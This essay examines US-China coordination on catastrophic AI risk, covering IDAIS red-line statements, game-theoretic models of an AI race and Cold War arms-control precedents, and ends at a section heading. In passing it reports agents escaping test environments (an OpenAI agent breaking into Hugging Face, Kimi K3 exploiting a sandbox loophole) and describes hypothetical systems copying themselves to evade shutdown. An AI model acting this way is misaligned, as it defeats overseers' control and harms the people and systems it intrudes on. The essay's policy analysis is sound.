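# Cooperating with China on catastrophic AI risk, and how that differs from foreign influence

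## The proposal to coordinate with China and who makes it

Some AI safety researchers argue that the United States and China must coordinate to avoid the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Coordination means that each country changes what it does because it expects the other to do the same, with or without a treaty. Supporters include leading computer scientists in both countries, former US officials, and some heads of American AI companies who also want to keep China behind. Critics respond that Beijing will not keep its word, that the United States should secure its lead first, or that calling for cooperation serves the Chinese state.

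Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, for example if a terrorist group used a model to help design a pathogen. It could happen by accident, if an AI system running a national power grid misread a fault and cut off hospitals and water pumps for weeks. It could also happen through loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not set and they can no longer stop it. For example, a system might copy itself to servers around the world to escape shutdown and keep acquiring money and computing power. Nothing on this scale has happened, and the nearest events are small. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) left its test environment during an OpenAI test in July 2026 and broke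 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

The United States and China matter most because their companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), described American companies as advancing the frontier with the best chips and large data centres, while Chinese companies try to spread cheaper, open models around the world. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open model (the trained numbers that make it work), and the developer cannot recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A danger that first appears in an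 American laboratory may therefore appear within a year in an open model, quite possibly a Chinese one.

People disagree about whether Chinese AI systems are advanced enough to pose the same dangers. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has publicly questioned whether they are. But The Korea Times reports that a US security firm found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sealed test environment.

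### Four proposals and two kinds of talks

"Cooperating with China" covers at least four proposals, and they differ a great deal in what they would cost.

Talking is the easiest form of cooperation. Officials or experts explain what worries them and how they would react to an accident. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials think the US benefits from these talks by learning about China's advances and weak points.

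As a further step, one side could share safety knowledge, such as its tests for dangerous abilities, its methods for monitoring agents, or an account of what went wrong in an incident. Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals often have a common interest in research of this kind, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". That exception matters because some of what a company knows about controlling a model also helps in building a better one.

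Red lines are things that no AI system may do, whoever built it. Examples from the World Economic Forum (2025) include making copies of itself without authorisation, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. A government that signed up to red lines would have to police its own companies, and the other government would want to know whether it did.

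Joint limits on development would require each state to give up the most. Each would slow or cap the training or release of its most capable systems, provided the other did the same. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, came close to proposing this in September 2026 when he called for a slowdown and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The two governments have not taken up the idea. Their summit later that month produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but, as Lee noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), neither side agreed to slow anything down.

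A person can favour one of these proposals and oppose another. President Trump, for example, agreed to the talks but has denounced efforts to constrain AI. An objection can also be stronger against one proposal than another. The possibility that Beijing would cheat is a weak objection to a telephone line but a serious one to joint limits, because a hidden breach of those limits might win the race.

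Diplomats also distinguish talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the dialogue that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Track 2 talks are between scientists or former officials who do not speak for a government and can therefore suggest ideas without committing anyone to them. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI since October 2019. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), counts twelve rounds, paid for by private funders and held through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions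 of AI terms side by side. This is a modest result for several years of meetings, though Li thinks modest efforts are the ones that survive.

Li also notes that Chinese institutions in this field are closer to the state than their Western counterparts, so a Western participant cannot always tell a Chinese colleague's own analysis from the government's position.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

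The Track 2 effort that deals most directly with catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened it in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that grew out of the first meeting, now organises the series.

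The first group met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Their statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), contained most of the ideas that later statements developed. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability (including open-source copies), monitor large data centres, and require outside audits of developers. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince a regulator, during training and again before release, that their system would not cross certain red lines, which the signatories had not yet defined. Developers would have to shut down every copy of any system that did cross one.

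They did so in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, where Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao and their colleagues recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to avert nuclear war, and proposed five rules:

- No system should be able to replicate or improve itself unless humans expressly approve and help.
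- No system should act to gain undue power or influence.
- No system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that do serious financial or comparable damage.
- No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

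Three of these rules concern what a system is *able* to do, whether or not it ever does it, which makes them stricter than they look. A developer who took the rule on self-improvement literally could not build certain systems at all, so this red line would in effect limit development.

The Beijing signatories also proposed a means of enforcement. Each country would register large models and training runs and adopt requirements in line with a global standard. An international audit would check those domestic rules, and countries that failed it would lose access to global markets. Developers would carry the burden of proof. The signatories repeated a request made at Ditchley Park that companies and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

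Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, so the agreement extended beyond universities. FAR.AI, the research non-profit that then housed the Safe AI Forum, wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and "expressed enthusiasm". This is an organiser's account of a polite meeting, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. The participants had also chosen to come, so their agreement is a poor guide to opinion among Chinese or American researchers at large.

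Six months later, in Venice, the group described AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it no matter who pays. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to prepare jointly for emergencies, require safety assurances from developers, and support research into independent verification, or ways to check another party's safety claims without having to trust that party. Zhang, one of the group's founders, later claimed in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements in drawing up policy, but he gave no example.

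Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, but at the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), they asked for safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation whose head, Brian Tse, signed the statement. Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, on the same trip.

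The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026 and dealt mainly with misuse. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed the resulting declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full text, Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Wide Harm to Society* (2026), the signatories urged states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities as a common threat and to commit to preventing it. On current trends, they expected groups or individuals with very few resources to gain, within a year, some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. They warned that biological misuse is not far behind. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delay in release, and to set these in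 a legal compact because voluntary promises would not be enough. They wanted developers to give vetted defenders early access and to check the identity of other users. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

London offers the easiest case for cooperation, since neither government gains when a criminal gang can switch off a power grid. The case is narrow, because a shared interest in stopping terrorists does not by itself give either state a reason to limit what it builds for its own use.

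A broader gathering in Singapore on 26 April 2025 dealt only with research. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the process behind *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists the technical problems they thought most needed work. A second meeting followed in May 2026. Contributors to its report included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all writing in their individual capacities. The Singapore process is probably the clearest example of the knowledge-sharing proposal without red lines or other limits.

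### What the researchers do not ask for

The scientists call for cooperation with China, but their texts make it fairly clear that they are not asking anyone to trust Beijing or share the most capable models. The texts do not discuss lifting US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The group has repeatedly asked for checks that would be of little use to people who took Chinese assurances at face value. The Beijing signatories wanted audits and a penalty for countries that fail them. In Venice the group asked for research into verification, and in Shanghai for red lines that outsiders can check. In London it asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate dangerous systems.

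The signatories at Ditchley Park, Beijing and London do not ask anyone to hand over model weights either. They are wary of open release. The London group wanted delays above all for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release, and asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. These measures might well affect China more, since Chinese companies have committed more to open models than American companies have. A critic could still worry about the Beijing text, in which IDAIS signatories called for broad access to AI's benefits and for visiting researcher programmes. Visitors may take home knowledge of more than safety methods. But the same signatories wanted to stop the spread of the most dangerous technologies, and access to AI's benefits is very different from access to model weights.

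Those three statements do not mention export controls. The omission proves little, because scientists from both countries could hardly have signed a shared position on chips. Other advocates of coordination have taken explicit positions on the controls. Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions and cooperate with China on pacing. China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" in its reply, which ABC News carried. The US government has also combined chip restrictions with cooperation. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that Bessent said the chip restrictions would stay.

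The scientists are also more cautious about the future than their reputation suggests. They write that AI "may" pose an existential risk, and the London signatories called their own measures against cyberattacks necessary but not sufficient. They do not vouch for the Chinese leadership's intentions in their statements, though some other advocates come closer to doing so. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that favours coordination, collects official Chinese remarks, including Xi's call for measures "to forestall loss of control". These are statements rather than actions, and they may mean something else in Beijing. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists at Stanford, doubted that Xi meant by this phrase what Western safety researchers mean, and thought that the party's use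 of it may include preserving human judgment and power more generally.

People often confuse whether coordination with China is necessary to avoid an AI catastrophe with whether calling for it is a sign of foreign influence. These are separate questions, because a claim's truth doesn't depend on whether a foreign state promotes it or a researcher with no government ties sincerely believes it.

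## Why one country's caution may not be enough

The case for coordination rests on a claim about how little one country can do alone:

1. The worst harms from advanced AI would cross borders.
2. More than one state can build systems that could cause them.
3. One state's caution does not remove the danger from another state's systems, and competition makes that caution hard to keep up.
4. So lasting safety needs some agreement between the states that can build such systems.

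The claim that harm crosses borders is strongest for engineered pathogens and loss of control. Neither a virus nor an AI system that copies itself would stay in the country where it began. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats an uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking) as a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. The claim is weaker for accidents such as a power-grid failure. Most of the harm would fall on the country that installed the faulty system, which would have good reason to prevent it whatever its rivals did.

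It is fairly clear that more than one state can build frontier AI, but less clear how far apart they are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, so they have a stake in the answer, though the figure fits the 3-to-12-month lag of open models. Tighter chip controls might widen the gap. For one country's caution to be enough, the gap must be longer than the time it takes to make such systems safe, and nobody knows how long that is. The same reasoning counts against a deal between only two countries. Without global enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up with a US-China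 halt in a couple of years.

It seems hard to deny that an American pause would leave a dangerous Chinese system just as dangerous to Americans. It is less clear whether competition makes developers less cautious. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives some evidence that it does, noting that OpenAI and other companies have opposed particular regulations because they said the rules would hurt the United States in its race with China. But competing firms can still be cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the danger is high enough, the leading firm stops some distance beyond what is safe and waits, even though the firm behind it keeps racing to catch up.

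States also don't necessarily need an agreement. One state might try to win first and then set the rules for everyone, or deter its rival by threatening sabotage. Two states might also both hold back without an agreement if each thought racing was too dangerous. Modeling the choice as a game helps show when an agreement would make a difference.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If there is no catastrophe, each gains V when neither races and E when both race. When only one races, it gains W and the other gets S, which is negative because the loser must live under a dominant rival. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is q if neither races, p if one does and r if both do.

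The numbers below are only illustrative. V is 10, W is 20, S is −10, E is 5, L is 100 and q is 2%. The last two columns differ only in how dangerous racing is.

| What the two states do | Payoff to a state | p = 15%, r = 20% | p = 5%, r = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | (1−q)V − qL | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| It races alone | (1−p)W − pL | 2 | 14 |
| It holds back while the other races | (1−p)S − pL | −23.5 | −14.5 |
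| Both race | (1−r)E − rL | −16 | −3.4 |

At the higher risks, a state whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 7.8 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets −16 by racing and −23.5 by holding back. Each state therefore does best to match the other, which makes this an assurance game, where mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. A state's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the state thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to do the same.

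At the lower risks, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 14 rather than 7.8 if the rival holds back, and −3.4 rather than −14.5 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −3.4, although each would get 7.8 if both held back. Trusting the rival doesn't solve the problem, because a state that felt sure of its rival's restraint would still gain by breaking the deal. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that lowers a cheater's payoff by more than 6.2, the difference between 14 and 7.8.

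Racing alone and mutual restraint have the same payoff when 20 − 120p = 7.8, which gives a p of about 10%. If p is higher, a state's best response to restraint is also restraint, and if p is lower, its best response is to race.

No government knows the true value of p, so each acts on the value it believes. Suppose Washington believes the higher values and Beijing the lower ones. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Knowing this, Washington races too, and by its own estimate both countries end up with −16. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough. If Beijing came to share Washington's estimate, mutual restraint would become stable without either side giving anything up. This is probably the best argument for joint research on how dangerous these systems are. The research carries a risk for advocates of coordination, though, because it might find that the danger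 is nearer 5%, which would give both governments more reason to race.

Beliefs about the prize, W, also matter. If W were 27 rather than 20, racing alone would beat mutual restraint even at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two officials could agree about the danger and still want opposite policies if one expects the winner to dominate the world and the other expects a modest commercial lead. A larger loss, L, favors restraint. At a 5% risk, restraint becomes the best reply to the other side's restraint once L passes about 307, so someone who counts human extinction as far worse than any national defeat might hold back even if catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

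### What the published models add

Researchers disagree about which of these games better describes the real race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon built a model of the race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model allows for both readings. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

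Roussel and colleagues vary four things: the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. They put the risk from racing at 15%, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause if the harm from losing control looks great enough, and both race if it looks small enough. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the result is either an assurance game or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses but its example doesn't stop the follower, which races because it sees a small chance of getting ahead.

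They also cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that growing fear of AI is making governments more likely to pause. This part is weaker, because a poll of the American public is little evidence of what officials in Washington think and almost no evidence of what officials in Beijing think. Two of the authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

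Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern using different mathematics. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, and when it is high, only restraint is. They wrote about firms but think the results might apply to the United States and China. The two-state game also has a high-risk region. If p stayed at 15% but a mutual race raised the danger above about 27%, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

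So the danger of racing is the strongest argument for an agreement when both governments consider that danger moderate. They would stop without a treaty if both thought racing was close to suicidal, and a treaty without penalties would fail if both thought it was fairly safe. Between these extremes, each government wants to hold back but needs a reason to expect that the other will too, which an agreement could provide.

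Some economists think this is too hopeful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat while misaligned AI is a future one. The paper models each state's payoff as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always lowers its own payoff. Some officials do talk this way. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so the model can't be used to judge whether fear of catastrophe would hold anyone back.

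*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is harder to answer because its model includes the danger. It concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, and that a higher risk can even widen the range of conditions in which states deploy an AI system they expect to do more harm than good. In the two-state game, for example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do (r = p). A state whose rival is already racing then faces the same expected loss either way, so it only has to compare E and S. Since 5 is better than −10, it races, however large L is.

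A state's choice therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If a second racer mainly causes both sides to skip tests and rush releases, the risk with two racers (r) is well above the risk with one (p), and catastrophe is again a reason not to race. If the first racer is already reckless, the second may add very little danger. This reasoning applies only to a state that expects its rival to race. If the rival is holding back, racing creates a danger that wasn't there before. The paper rules out this case by assuming that the prize is so close to winner-takes-all that neither side dares to wait.

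### "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how much safety competitors would give up. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

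A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, while a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team slightly lowers its safety level s, it improves its chance of winning, which gives it a benefit of se/μ per unit of safety given up, where e is enmity. It also adds danger in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The benefit and the added danger balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both teams choose half of full safety, and the race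 ends in disaster half the time.

A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, and it always lowers the danger. Lower enmity does too. The results for the number of teams and for what they know are less obvious. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
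| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team has more rivals to beat and less chance of winning by skill alone. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the danger because a team can then tell when gambling is worthwhile. If everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it sets safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The danger is greatest when two teams are nearly equal and know it. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little.

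This complicates the case for more openness between the United States and China, and it seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ mostly because the players can do different things with the information. The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. The firms in the 2026 model can change speed at any time, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and that prospect discourages the rival from speeding up in the first place. If the change goes unnoticed for long, the rival has time to build a lead before the other firm responds.

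Together, the two results suggest that evidence that a rival is keeping to a limit encourages restraint, whereas news that it is only weeks behind may weaken it. Governments would find it hard to share the first kind of information without the second, since an inspector who checks a training run against a limit also learns something about how advanced the run is.

The 2013 model is simple, and its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but real developers need some control over a system before anyone can use it. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than its worst enemy winning. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than losing to China would expect more caution than the model predicts. On the other hand, every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are, while real developers may well underestimate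 the danger.

The finding about enmity is probably the most useful one for diplomacy. In the two-team example, halving enmity cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when everything is public. The authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging American and Chinese projects is hard to imagine now, but if each government feared the other's success a little less, both would have less reason to neglect safety.

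### Is racing ever in a country's interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the argument by appealing only to a country's self-interest. They reject the view that a country, usually the United States, should speed up its development to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means systems at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.

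The case for racing to build AGI rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; it gives whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country; national security depends on who gets this advantage; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. The paper first accepts all four and argues that racing is still a bad idea.

A country that solves the technical problem of controlling AI has dealt with only one of several dangers. Even if its AGI were perfectly obedient, a frightened rival could launch a preventive attack, a domestic group could use the system to seize power, or companies could slowly hand over decisions to machines because each felt it had to keep up. Much of the remedy is social, including legislation and diplomacy, which faster computers don't speed up.

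Another reason is the effect of a race on safety research. Supporters of racing often say that more advanced models help researchers learn how to control such models. One reply is that much of this research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails. A race also gives researchers less time. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

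A country with a slightly better AI system than its rival may not be able to dominate that rival, and a large lead may be hard to keep. Spies can steal a model's weights, competitors can train their own models on its outputs, and a government that expected to lose might sabotage the leader's data centres. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could create a large lead, but it would also make it harder for the winner to keep control of its systems.

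The paper sums this up in a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game.

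The last change matters more than it may seem. Before it, a state still never does worse by racing, although the authors write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the extra value of cooperation gives it a positive reason for restraint, and much of that value depends on the two countries managing to cooperate, which critics doubt. The authors reasonably ask readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but this step also changes the ordering of the payoffs.

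Another, more practical objection is that if China is going to race anyway, the United States faces most of the danger whatever it does, and holding back only makes a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They reply that no such certainty exists, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. This seems right, but their argument still depends on how likely China is to hold back. In their final table, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is at least about one-third likely to hold back. If the state puts that chance at one in ten, the same numbers favor racing.

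### The three risks of a race, and whether China is in one

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers whether one country's caution is enough. The three risks in the title are that the United States loses the race, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of the winning system.

Losing is the simplest of these. A country that starts a race on the assumption that it will win may have misjudged its opponent.

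AI could lead to war in several ways. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capability is also much harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so two governments might each believe they were ahead. And a state that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead might strike while it still could, perhaps in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. There are reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily reckless. The political scientist James Fearon also thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. Even so, a mistaken fear of a first strike can make governments quick to shoot.

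One argument about loss of control doesn't depend on anyone being reckless. If several actors each decide for themselves whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each actor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that somebody goes ahead is 10% with one actor, 19% with two and 41% with five. Better judgement in one country doesn't correct mistakes made in the others.

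Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They think talk of a race comes mainly from Americans, and partly from companies that benefit from it. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that the United States could provoke a race by talking about one.

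China might look much the same from outside if it had a secret superintelligence programme, and Roussel and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. Even the public evidence is mixed. They mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a company's plan, but the government could quickly adopt a similar one. A critic could therefore accept all three risks and still want the United States to race. If the United States held back and China did not, an American defeat would become far more likely and the danger of losing control would remain.

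Part of the paper's advice holds up even if this critic is right. The paper recommends that the United States invest in safety research on its own and share the results, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one country finds a way to keep advanced AI under control and publishes it, others will probably use it.

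The claim that one country's caution may not be enough is too broad, because it applies to pauses but not to every safety method. A pause protects other countries only while nobody else goes ahead, but a safety method can protect people wherever a developer adopts it. Without an agreement, how far a method spreads probably depends on how burdensome it is. Developers in both countries would have little reason to refuse a technique that took a few days to apply, but they would be tempted to skip one that delayed each new model by six months, for the same reason that they would be tempted to break a pause.

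## What earlier agreements between rivals show

Governments have been tempted to cheat on burdensome safety measures before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made agreements on nuclear tests, missiles, naval encounters, smallpox, germ weapons and the ozone layer, while each kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready to use against the other. Most of these agreements worked at least partly, and one failed badly. To help explain why, this section looks at whether both sides feared the same harm, whether each could see if the other was cheating, how many parties had to agree, and what a cheater stood to gain.

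No court can force a powerful state to keep an agreement with a rival. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains, states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity, with each complying only as long as the other does. This fails if the other side doesn't notice a breach, or notices only after the breach has decided the contest.

### Nuclear weapons

The first and most ambitious proposal for nuclear control, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States presented it to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. One explanation is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in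 American dominance. The United States was then the only country with the bomb and would have kept its weapons until the new system was working. Other explanations include the growing hostility between the two countries, worries about sovereignty, and American domestic politics.

Later agreements required much less. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and both men came away afraid of a war that neither wanted. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. Only two parties had to agree, and neither could gain anything by cheating, because the agreement placed no limits on either side. A hotline only helps if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American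 counterpart.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People in both the United States and the Soviet Union feared radioactive fallout, which drifted across borders and turned up in milk and children's teeth. Cheating was easy to detect because a test in the open air scatters debris that other countries can collect. The negotiators left out underground tests because they were hard to tell from earthquakes and the Soviet Union would not admit as many inspectors as the United States wanted.

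The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was easy to keep because it still allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had little to gain from cheating when they could legally test underground, and they carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963. The treaty therefore reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. It was useful even without every country's agreement. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in the open air in October 1964, but the American and Soviet governments still kept to the ban.

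In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting their missiles. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each. They limited defences because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Each side checked the other's compliance by photographing its missile silos and large radars from satellites, and both promised not to interfere.

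A small violation would not have changed much, because the United States and the Soviet Union each already had more than a thousand land-based missiles. The Soviet Union did break the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States spotted it by satellite in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty remained in force until 2002, when the United States openly withdrew.

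SALT I had a more serious gap, because it limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries soon fitted several warheads to one missile. An AI agreement could have a similar gap. If two governments capped the computing power used to train a model, their companies would have more reason to look for methods that achieved the same result with less.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also signed in May 1972, is less famous and may be more useful as a model. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The two navies agreed on signals, safe distances and a ban on simulated attacks, and their officers met every year to review complaints. A captain could see at once if the other ship broke a rule. Neither side had to give up any ships, and a crew gained almost nothing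 by causing a collision. The agreement lasted through the worst years of US-Soviet relations in the 1980s.

Nuclear agreements get much of the attention partly because there are so many of them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than a dozen with verification requirements over more than 50 years. He finds only two other major arms agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

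### What the Pugwash scientists contributed

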